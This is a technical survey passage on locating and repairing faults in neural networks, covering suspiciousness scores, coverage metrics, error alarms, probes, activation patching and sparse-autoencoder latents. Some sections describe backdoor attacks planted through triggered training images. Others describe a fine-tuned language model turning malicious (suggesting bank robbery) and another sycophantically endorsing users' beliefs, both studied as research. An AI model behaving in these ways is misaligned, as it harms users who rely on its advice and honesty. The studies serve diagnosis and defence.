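Among weights that lead to the same output unit, the gradient depends only on how active the sending unit was. The weight from S supported the correct answer more than any other, but Arachne still selects it because increasing it further would help correct the miss. The two measures find weights where a change would be effective, which are not necessarily the weights that are wrong.

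*NeuRecover* (2022), which describes Arachne as earlier work, says that this step identifies "the weight causing misclassification". Sohn and colleagues are more careful, noting that the weight with the highest impact does not necessarily cause the failure, which is why they also use the gradient. They leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, since nobody put one there.

To find new values, the 2019 version uses particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 100 candidate sets of values and repeatedly moves each one towards the best set it has found so far and the best set that any candidate has found. (Later versions use a different search.) It scores a candidate on the failing inputs and on 200 inputs that the network had classified correctly:

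fitness = (number corrected + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (number still correct + 1) / (loss on correct inputs + 1)

### Did the chosen weights matter?

Sohn and colleagues stopped training three image classifiers early, at 85 to 87 per cent accuracy on their training images, and tried to correct one misclassification at a time. They counted an attempt as successful if it corrected the error without causing a new one on any of the 200 other images. In 30 attempts per network, Arachne succeeded 20 per cent of the time on pictures of clothing, 63 per cent on traffic signs and 37 per cent on CIFAR-10. Selecting weights by gradient alone succeeded 27 per cent of the time on traffic signs and 20 per cent on CIFAR-10. Selecting random weights from the same layer never succeeded.

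Random weight selection is a weak baseline for comparison. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 4,096 × 10 = 40,960 weights, most of which lead to classes unrelated to a given mistake, so changing one at random is unlikely to repair it. The paper states that the two simpler methods selected as many weights as there were failing inputs, which means one in this experiment. Arachne has no such limit, and it selected about five weights on average in a later experiment with five failing inputs.

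That later experiment gives better evidence that the selection picks up something about the failure. The researchers repaired the network on five images at a time, 30 times, drawing the images either from a single kind of mistake or from all mistakes. When every image was a cat that the CIFAR-10 network had misclassified as a dog, Arachne selected 86 different weights in total. With mixed mistakes it selected 145, although each repair selected about the same number. The selections therefore overlap more when the mistakes are of the same kind, but 86 is still a lot of candidate weights for one kind of mistake.

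### What broke elsewhere

The repairs aimed at cats mistaken for dogs reduced that mistake by 27.5 per cent on the training images and 21.3 per cent on unseen test images, so their effect extended beyond the five pictures used to make them. They also changed the answers for other images, and the table gives the average number of the 10,000 test images whose answers became right or wrong. It includes an alternative to repair, training the network further on the same failing and correct inputs.

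| Network and method | Became right | Became wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106 | 98 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10, further training | 549 | 452 | +97 |
| Clothing, Arachne | 67 | 89 | −22 |
| Clothing, further training | 141 | 122 | +19 |

Arachne caused far fewer new errors than further training did, but it also fixed fewer, and on clothing images it caused more errors than it fixed. On CIFAR-10, the repaired network recognised 90 more cats but 51 fewer dogs, and dogs made up about half of the new errors. Predictions changed for almost none of the 200 protected images, so checking only those would have missed the damage.

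The lost accuracy adds up when engineers keep making repairs. In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues fully trained the CIFAR-10 network and tried to repair 20 failures one after another. Fifteen repairs succeeded, but accuracy on 5,000 unseen images fell from 72.3 to 70.0 per cent, so the network classified about 115 fewer of them correctly. The journal version, *Arachne* (2023), reports that its repairs carry over to 61.3 per cent of unseen misbehaviour on average, against 10.2 per cent for a competing technique.

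Sohn and colleagues conclude that Arachne shifts a network's priorities without teaching it anything new, and they recommend it as a stopgap until proper retraining. The weights it locates may therefore not be the cause of the failure. If changing them makes the network choose "cat" over "dog" in doubtful cases, they are a convenient place to make that trade-off, but the network may confuse the two animals because of its earlier layers or its training images.

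### Blame depends on the requirement

Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, adapt Arachne's two measures to unfair treatment. Their method divides the data by a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and by whether the network's answer was right. It calculates the gradient and forward impact for each group and selects the weights that contribute most to the unfair behaviour. A particle swarm then looks for values that improve a fairness measure chosen by the user. One such measure is the difference in how often two groups receive a favourable prediction:

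SPD = P(favourable | disadvantaged group) − P(favourable | advantaged group)

If a model approves 30 per cent of women's loan applications and 50 per cent of men's, the SPD is −0.2. A repair could bring it to zero by approving more women or by rejecting more men, so the search also has to account for accuracy.

Openja and colleagues report that FairFLRep improved fairness more consistently than Arachne on four face-image datasets and four tables of personal data, while preserving accuracy. They found that a repair method had to account for fairness both when choosing which weights to change and when searching for their new values. The blamed weights therefore depend on the requirement, so an engineer who divides the data by race instead of gender may get a different set from the same network.

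### Comparing a faulty network with a clean one

The strongest evidence that a few neurons can be responsible for a fault comes from deliberately corrupted networks. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, among other defects. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding training images with a hidden trigger, such as a small block of pixels, and labelling them all as one class. The trained network behaves normally except on images with the trigger.

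Their method, SHARPEN, estimates each neuron's contribution to the output with Shapley values, the rule that DivExplorer uses to divide a slice's divergence among its conditions. Exact values would take too long to compute for a large network, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which compares activations with those on reference images and passes the contributions back through the layers in a single sweep. To locate a backdoor, it does this for the corrupted network and for the same network before the attack, using the same triggered image:

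score of neuron j = | contribution in the corrupted network − contribution in the clean network |

SHARPEN averages the differences within each layer, then picks the layers with the highest averages and the highest-scoring neurons in them. In one test, repairs worked best with 20 neurons. Smaller sets missed some neurons that mattered, and larger sets made the search for new weights harder.

Sun and colleagues also repaired random neurons and the lowest-ranked ones, a control that DeepFault's evaluation lacks. The table shows how much each repair reduced the unwanted behaviour, as a percentage of its original level. The second defect is a weakness to adversarial images, which contain tiny deliberate changes that mislead the network. The third is racial unfairness in a model that predicts income.

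| Defect | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons | Highest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99.1 |
| Adversarial weakness | 0.5 | 0.7 | 95.0 |
| Racial unfairness | 36.4 | 16.7 | 90.8 |

For the first two defects, the success of the repair depended almost entirely on which neurons were chosen. The unfairness was less concentrated, since repairing random neurons removed over a third of it. Repairing the highest-ranked neurons reduced accuracy by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.4 per cent for the three defects. Some other repairs reduced it more. Removing the same kind of backdoor from a larger network, VGG-16, lowered accuracy by 11.3 per cent, from 90.7 to about 80.4 per cent.

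Sun and colleagues suggest that the lowest-ranked neurons matter more for normal performance than for the defect, because changing them can reduce accuracy without much benefit. That fits the income model, which lost 3.1 per cent of its accuracy, but not the two image tasks, where the loss was about 0.1 per cent.

The backdoor result is convincing but hard to extend to ordinary failures. The researchers trained the network normally for 100 passes through the training data, then added the backdoor in ten more, so most differences between the two networks relate to the attack. No such comparison is available for a pedestrian detector that misses small pedestrians, because it has no earlier version that found them, and if it had one, the engineers could go back to using it.

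### Why a fault rarely sits in one neuron

All of these methods score individual parts, but networks usually spread information across many of them. In a distributed representation, a property of the input corresponds to a pattern of activations over several units, and each unit takes part in several patterns. Eniser and colleagues select a set of neurons because an output combines the effects of many neurons and naming a single defective one "has limited value".

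A small example shows what this does to a repair. Let s be how small a pedestrian appears and d how dark their clothing is, and suppose two units carry both properties (the activation function does not matter here):

a₁ = 0.6s + 0.8d

a₂ = 0.8s − 0.6d

Neither unit stands for size or darkness alone, but the next layer can recover size as 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ and darkness, d, as 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂. Suppose the detector has learned to subtract 0.5d from its confidence, so it misses people in dark coats. It does this by subtracting 0.4a₁ and adding 0.3a₂.

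An engineer who could see this would correct both weights, removing the darkness penalty without affecting anything else. Blaming only the first unit and canceling its contribution would add 0.4a₁, or 0.24s + 0.32d, to the confidence. The penalty for dark clothing would shrink from 0.5 to 0.18, but the confidence for small pedestrians, and for anything small that resembles one, would rise by up to 0.24 (with s running from 0 to 1). The fault is a direction in the space of activations that doesn't line up with any single unit, so repairing a few units can partly succeed and cause side effects, as Arachne's repairs did.

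Scores are also less informative when one neuron responds to unrelated things. Suppose the 10,000 images include 40 people in wheelchairs, and the detector misses 30 of them. A neuron that responded only to wheelchairs would have a Tarantula score of 0.99. If it also responded to 960 people pushing bicycles, of whom the detector misses 20, it would be active on 50 failed and 950 passed images, and its score would drop to 0.55. A neuron unrelated to failure scores 0.5, so this one would barely stand out, even though the detector still misses 30 of the 40 people in wheelchairs.

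Engineers could count activity along directions, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of in single neurons. This might separate wheelchairs from bicycles. It would not rule out neuron C as the cause, because a feature that correctly represents small pedestrians would still be active on most of the misses.

There is also no known correct answer to settle such cases. Researchers who test tools for finding faults in training programs can plant a known fault, and *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* records each one in its benchmark down to the layer, such as a wrong activation function in layers 1 and 3. But when a network makes ordinary errors, nobody has a list of the neurons that a tool should rank highest.

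## Do unusual activations predict wrong outputs?

A suspiciousness score applies to a single neuron. Other methods compare the whole pattern of activations that an input produces with the patterns from the training data. The assumption is that a network is more likely to be wrong about inputs unlike those it was trained on. If so, engineers can use the comparison to choose tests, or to raise an alarm while the component is running and no labels are available to check its output.

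The claims that an activation pattern is unusual, that the output is probably wrong, and that someone has found the cause each need their own evidence. An input can produce an unusual pattern and still lead to a correct output, and an alarm triggered by unusual patterns can predict errors well without showing what is wrong with the network.

### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of code lines that run at least once. For networks, *DeepXplore* (2017) counts neurons instead. The neuron coverage of a test set T is the share of the network's neurons N that at least one test activates above a threshold t:

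NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer. In a network of four neurons, if one image activates neurons 1 and 2 and another activates neurons 2 and 3, coverage is 75 per cent.

Measured neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage in eight networks before altering any images. It averaged 86 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 per cent at 0.75.

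### Why the early correlations were misleading

*DeepXplore* presents coverage as a measure of how thorough testing is. Later studies seemed to support this because coverage usually rose when researchers added adversarial images. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, added 5,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary test images for a digit classifier. Neuron coverage rose only from 42.7 to 45.5 per cent, but a variant that checks whether activations fall outside the range seen in training rose from 6.5 to 43.5 per cent.

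Adding images can never lower coverage or the number of errors, and these images were designed to cause errors. Coverage and errors would therefore rise together even if high coverage did not help expose faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument based on a preliminary experiment. Coverage criteria divide the possible activations into many small regions. Adversarial images occur throughout these regions, while natural images are very sparse. Li and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies probably found faults because they searched for adversarial images, and that high coverage contributed little. The search is a confounder because it produces both the new activation patterns and the errors.

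Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage goes with more wrong outputs by raising coverage deliberately. They took two standard attacks for creating adversarial images and added a term that rewards more even activation across a layer. Varying the term's weight produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network, for every combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only 2 were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative.

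One experiment suggests how a program can raise coverage without testing a network more thoroughly. The researchers took 300 images that a network had classified correctly, 30 of each digit, and altered them until coverage was about 40 per cent higher. The network then classified 45 per cent of them as 8s. Images of 8s tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so adding traces of an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

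The added term competes with the attack, so a larger weight raises coverage but also makes the attack less successful. On average, the attack fooled the network 65 per cent of the time without the term and 35 per cent at the highest weight. Because of this, the negative correlations don't prove that coverage hides faults; they are affected by another confounder, which works in the opposite direction from the one in the early studies. The experiment does show that raising coverage is not a reliable way to expose more failures.

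*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines NLC, a measure from 2023 that replaces the threshold with the spread of the activations. Adding tests can reduce this spread. If two images give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding images that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids such drops by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42 per cent.

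Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also point out that coverage studies have focused on adversarial examples and hardly examined ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. There is therefore little evidence on whether coverage would help a team find failures like the pedestrian detector's misses.

### Measuring how surprising one input is

Coverage describes a set of tests, so an engineer can't use it to identify individual suspect images. The two surprise adequacy measures of Kim, Feldt and Yoo score each input separately. Both start from the input's activation trace α(x), the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons.

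The likelihood version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one:

LSA(x) = −log f(x), with f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

For a classifier, the sum covers the m training inputs xᵢ that the network assigns to the same class as x. K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide. An input whose trace is far from all the training traces has a low density f and therefore a high surprise.

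The distance version also takes the other classes into account:

DSA(x) = d₁ / d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from the input's trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class, and d₂ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. Suppose the detector reports "no pedestrian" for an image whose trace lies 3 units from the nearest "no pedestrian" training trace. If that training trace lies 4 units from the nearest "pedestrian" trace, the image's surprise is 3/4 = 0.75. If d₁ were 1 unit instead of 3, the surprise would be 0.25.

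Among ordinary test images of digits and objects, the networks were less accurate on the more surprising ones. The researchers also used surprise to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the distance-based measure of surprise computed on all neurons, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 for digits and 0.72 to 0.93 for the object photographs in CIFAR-10.

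These scores depend heavily on the layer and the attack. For one attack on the digit network, the likelihood version had an AUROC of 0.99 in the first layer but only 0.38 in the last hidden layer, where the misleading images were usually less surprising than the ordinary ones. In one deep layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.998 for one version of an attack but 0.52, close to chance, for another. An engineer who doesn't yet know what kind of failure to expect has no sure way to choose the layer.

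### Comparing the layers with the output

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) introduced SelfChecker, which reads several layers instead of one. It relies on the observation that a network's inner layers sometimes indicate the right class even when the last layer gives the wrong one.

For every layer and class, SelfChecker estimates the density of the training traces, much as the likelihood version of surprise does. It also uses validation images with known labels to select which layers to check for each predicted class. For a new input, it finds the class with the highest density in each selected layer, and raises an alarm if this class differs from the network's output in most of those layers. In one example, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the classes with the highest density in its three layers were 1, 6 and 6.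 After raising an alarm, SelfChecker runs a second vote to find the most likely answer, and cancels the alarm if this is the network's original answer.

SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56 per cent of wrong outputs and 2.04 per cent of correct ones across ten combinations of image dataset and network. The share of wrong outputs it flagged ranged from 42 per cent on pictures of clothing to 84 per cent on a dataset with 100 classes.

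A much simpler alarm would go off whenever the network's confidence is low. Xiao and colleagues consider confidence unreliable because 75 per cent of one network's errors had a confidence above 70 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show that confidence is unreliable, since the correct answers may have had even higher confidence. The published comparison of alarms covers three other detectors but not a simple confidence threshold.

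In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and Gopinath (2024) had trouble reproducing the results of SelfChecker and of DeepInfer, a rival tool that uses the network's weights to derive conditions on its inputs. They had even more trouble running either tool on other models and data. The two tools also calculate measures with the same name differently, so their published scores are not directly comparable. On a common set of tests, a modified DeepInfer generally performed best.

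Detectors built from training data also have a more basic limit. Xiao and colleagues assume that the inputs the system receives in use resemble the training and validation data. If the car moves to a foggier city, the error rates of both the alarm and the detector may change.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an alarm for the invented pedestrian detector flags 80 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of correct ones. On the 10,000 test images, it gives these results:

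| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 336 | 84 | 420 |
| Detected pedestrian | 958 | 8,622 | 9,580 |
| Total | 1,294 | 8,706 | 10,000 |

Only 336 of the 1,294 alarms, or 26 per cent, are real. The general formula is:

P(wrong | alarm) = s · p / (s · p + q · (1 − p))

Here p is the component's failure rate, s is the share of failures the alarm flags and q is the share of correct outputs it flags. When failures are rare, the many correct outputs produce most of the alarms even if q is small. If the detector missed 42 pedestrians in 10,000, about 3 per cent of the outputs flagged by the same alarm would be failures. The AUROC would not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common failures are.

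The alarm is still informative. An image with an alarm is about six times as likely to be a miss as an average image, and the miss rate among images without one is about 1 per cent. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Three false alarms for every real one are easily tolerable for a team choosing images to inspect, but not for a car that brakes at every alarm.

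SelfChecker shows the same effect on DAVE-2, a network that steers a car. It flagged 201 of 203 anomalous cases and raised false alarms on 9.37 per cent of normal ones. Its F1 score was only 49.88 per cent, which implies that about 400 alarms, roughly two in three, were false.

### Probes on language models

A similar alarm for a language model usually takes the form of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The simplest kind calculates a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

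P(answer is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and position in the text. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using answers already marked right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probe reads the activations after the question but before the model starts to answer. It predicted success better than chance on trivia, but success at mathematical reasoning was harder to predict. A probe at this point can succeed just by separating hard questions from easy ones, which doesn't help much in finding what goes wrong in a particular answer.

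*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies a probe to activations from the early part of the answer, in models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. One test used 412 answers that had not stated a conclusion within their first 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so this score could easily be off by several hundredths. A language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text did better. The activations still provided some signal in comparisons between two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty cannot explain the difference.

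Activations also encode what the model has written, so it is important to compare a probe with a reader of the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that in the usual setting, where a model writes a free answer, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. It also warns that rough rules for marking answers can create a false signal. For example, if a program marks correct answers as wrong because of their wording, a probe may learn to predict the wording.

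The paper avoids these problems with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Wrong proposals look the same as right ones, and a control given only the proposal scores 0.500, which is chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scores reached 0.59, so the activations contained information that the output did not fully reflect. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output scores 0.54. Activations can therefore provide information beyond the output, but only when the model has computed part of the answer.

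Probes also transfer unevenly to new tasks, so a good score on one task is weak evidence that a probe will work on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studies probes that separate true statements from false ones, a related but different problem from predicting a model's own errors. A probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred weakly. The second probe also reached 0.96 once the prompt told the model to judge whether the statement was true. On harder tasks, transfer failed because the activations for true and false statements remained mixed.

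### Predicting an error without explaining it

Neuron C in the invented detector responds to small pedestrians. An alarm that goes off whenever C is active would flag 84 per cent of the misses and 30 per cent of the successful detections. Its AUROC would be 0.77, about the same as the probe's AUROC on unfinished answers.

This alarm predicts errors even though the pattern that triggers it is not unusual, since nearly a third of the images produce it. The alarm also does not identify the cause of an error. The detector may miss small pedestrians because the training set has too few of them, the camera's resolution is too low, or another program shrinks the images before the detector receives them. The alarm would go off on the same images in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

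## When does an association with failure show a cause?

An activation that is high on failed inputs may help to produce the failures, may result from them, or may only mark inputs that are hard for another reason. Records of inputs, activations and results can't separate these cases, because the activation and the failures occur together in all of them. An engineer can separate them with an intervention, which means running the same input again, changing the activation, letting the rest of the network compute as usual and checking whether the output changes. Anyone with access to a network can set any of its activations to any value, whereas nobody can change only the pedestrian's size in a recorded street scene.

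### Changing one activation

Suppose the last steps of the pedestrian detector use three units. O responds to a human outline, H to the texture of a hedge, and C is the neuron from the earlier examples that responds to small pedestrians. The detector reports a pedestrian if this score is above zero:

s = 2·O + 0.5·C − max(0, 3·H − 1)

A fourth unit, E = max(0, −s), is active whenever the detector finds nothing, and no later calculation uses its value. On an image of a small pedestrian beside a hedge, O is 1, C is 2 and H is 2. The score is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, so the detector misses the pedestrian and E is 2.

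Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, either zero or the unit's average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value from another input, in three steps:

1. Run the network on a comparison input and store its activations. Here it is the same pedestrian in front of a plain wall, where H is only 0.2 and the detector succeeds with a score of 3.
2. Run the network on the failed input, but overwrite the chosen activation with the stored one.
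3. Let the remaining layers compute, and compare the new output with the old one.

Each test needs its own run, which is slow for a network with millions of candidates. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The program uses a single backward pass to calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every activation, then multiplies each gradient by the change a test would have made to that activation. On the missed image, the gradient for H is −3.

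| Change on the missed image | Actual change in score | Gradient estimate | Pedestrian found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H from 2 to 0 (zero ablation) | +5 | +6 | Yes |
| H from 2 to 0.6 (its average) | +4.2 | +4.2 | Yes |
| H from 2 to 0.2 (patching) | +5 | +5.4 | Yes |
| C from 2 to 0 | −1 | −1 | No |
| E from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

H is a cause of this miss. C is active on most misses, but removing it lowers the score, so it was helping. Removing E does nothing, and patching H brings E down to 0 while C stays at 2, so E is a consequence of H.

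The estimate is accurate only while the gradient stays roughly constant. On the image with the plain wall, H is too low to affect the score, so the gradient is zero. The estimated effect of raising H to 2 is therefore zero, but the score would drop from 3 to −2.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model, a property is usually a direction across many neurons, as size and dark clothing were in the two-unit example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions. It converts the activations h of one layer into a much longer list z, then reconstructs h from z. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write the two steps as:

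z = α(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b so that the reconstruction ĥ is close to h while only a few entries of z are active at a time. The function α helps by setting weak entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the activations. In the two-unit example, an ideal autoencoder would learn a size latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a darkness latent with direction (0.8, −0.6).

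Researchers usually name a latent after the texts that activate it most, but the link between the latent and those texts is again only an association. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) amplified latents that seemed to stand for a model's disclaimers about being an AI. One model then switched to a contemplative voice, and another began to write as a collective "we".

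### OpenAI's latent attribution

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used latents to investigate a failure in GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. After they trained it further on wrong advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

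The researchers had an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, too many to test one by one. They kept the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most after the extra training and tested those by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations at every token. Ten latents controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding one of them, which the researchers called "toxic persona", made the original model malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the retrained models.

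The weak point is how the 1,000 candidates were chosen. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents that differ most between two models need not cause the behaviour. A latent's activation might rise because the retrained model writes in a different style, and the activation of a latent that does cause the behaviour might rise only slightly if the output is very sensitive to it. Comparing activations also requires a second, healthy model.

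Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate what mean ablation of each latent would do. Let L be the log-loss of an answer the model has written, which is higher when the answer is less probable. At one token of the prompt, the activations are a, their average over many prompts is ā, the gradient of L is g, and the latent's direction is d. The estimated rise in L from removing the latent is:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

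Suppose latent X is 10 above its average, with a gradient of −0.01 along its direction, and latent Y is 3 above its average, with a gradient of −0.4. Then δ is 0.1 for X and 1.2 for Y. By this estimate, removing Y would make the answer about 3.3 times less likely and removing X would have little effect, even though X ranks well above Y by activation.

The researchers averaged δ over the prompt and subtracted the value for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, which largely cancels whatever the two answers share. They did this for 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give wrong health advice and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. They then steered with the 100 highest-ranked latents and had GPT-5 grade the answers.

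In both cases, more of these latents changed the behaviour than among the 100 latents with the largest differences in activation, and the average change was larger. The same latent ranked first in both, and steering with it raised malicious answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsements by 40 per cent. It is most active on heated political writing, so the researchers call it "provocative".

Steering with a latent's direction shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, often at a strength the experimenter chooses. It is weaker evidence that the latent's natural activity produced a particular answer. Attribution addresses that question more directly, because a latent that was inactive on the prompt cannot score highly just because steering with it works well.

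A cause can also be something missing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Restoring one of them, which is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply, brought malicious answers below 1 per cent in every affected model. Many of the latents that most reduced malicious answers when restored did little to make the original model malicious when suppressed, so they seem to protect against the behaviour rather than drive it. Suspiciousness scores such as Tarantula would rank such latents low because they are inactive when the model fails.

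Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared association and intervention in four language models, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They used two methods to predict the effect of removing a latent: the gradient, and a regression of the answer's log-probability on the latent's activation. When removal had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the regression in 17 to 35 per cent.

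The regression did worse than a coin toss partly because the scoring counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The regression used only the activation at the last token, so it predicted no effect for latents that were active only earlier in the prompt. Regressions that covered all positions mostly fixed this but still overstated the effects overall. The gradient estimate was off by more than half for most latents when the researchers steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation.

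### Does finding the place help to make the repair?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested how useful localisation is in practice, using facts stored in language models. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name reduces this to 0.001. Causal tracing then reruns the noisy prompt with the original activations restored at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers. A large recovery suggests that those activations carry the fact.

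The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. The main editing method, ROME, changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

Tracing results did little to predict how well ROME's edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, which ROME's developers had chosen from average tracing results, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

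ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers also tested other methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. Much of the variance therefore remained to be explained, but tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent.

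Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that editing one layer can override information that builds up in others. Tracing shows where the information passes during a run, but that may not be the best place to change it. They do not conclude that the tracing results are wrong, and they tested only short English prompts on two fairly small models.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a later paper on removing and editing facts, defends localisation but criticises the choice of target. It argues that tracing and attribution patching tend to select the parts that extract a fact for the output, when edits would last better in the parts that look it up. In its experiments, both methods changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. This would explain why a strong effect on the output is a poor guide to where to edit, but it also means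 that engineers need to understand the mechanism before choosing the place.

### Two routes to the same error

Interventions can also mislead about the cause itself. Suppose two units, A and B, are both active on a missed pedestrian, and either is enough to make the detector report an empty road. Removing A changes nothing because B remains, and removing B changes nothing because A remains. Only removing both corrects the miss. If the miss needs both units, removing either one corrects it, and adding the two effects counts the same correction twice. The interaction measures the discrepancy:

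interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

If the correction counts as 1, the interaction is +1 when either unit is enough and −1 when the error needs both.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by patching one component already includes such interactions. As a result, in a well-studied part of the language model GPT-2, some components appeared to have no effect, and others appeared more important than they were.

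Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a case of redundancy among three latents. The model still handled unrelated tasks when they suppressed any one of them, but it answered with placeholder text when they suppressed all three at the same strength. Suppressing three latents also disturbs the model more than suppressing one, so their protocol includes matched random directions as a control.

Patching in both directions helps in simple cases. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that each direction finds all the parts of one kind of circuit but overlooks some parts of the other. If either unit is enough to cause the miss, copying A's value from the failed run into a successful run will cause a miss, which reveals A. If the miss needs both units, copying a value from the successful run into the failed one reveals each of them. Engineers seldom know in advance which case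 they have, so they should test both directions and then remove the likely causes together. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs.

### Parts that step in after a removal

Redundant routes are both active before anyone intervenes, but in some networks a part becomes important only after another is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between tokens), another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training and might have made the network robust to missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same effect for many individual attention heads, the parallel parts of such a layer, though the compensation is incomplete.

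In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads can hide the effect of removing other attention heads in GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name to the output, and over such sentences the right name outscores the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, so an engineer who tested only that removal would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. The reduction is small because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

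The remedy is to measure every other component twice, with the suspected part in place and with it removed:

score of u = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u while S is present

Let S be the suspected part and u another component. In an invented example, if removing u has an effect of 0.02 with S present and 0.30 with S removed, u scores the difference, 0.28, and is probably a backup for S. A component whose removal has an effect of 0.30 in both cases scores zero.

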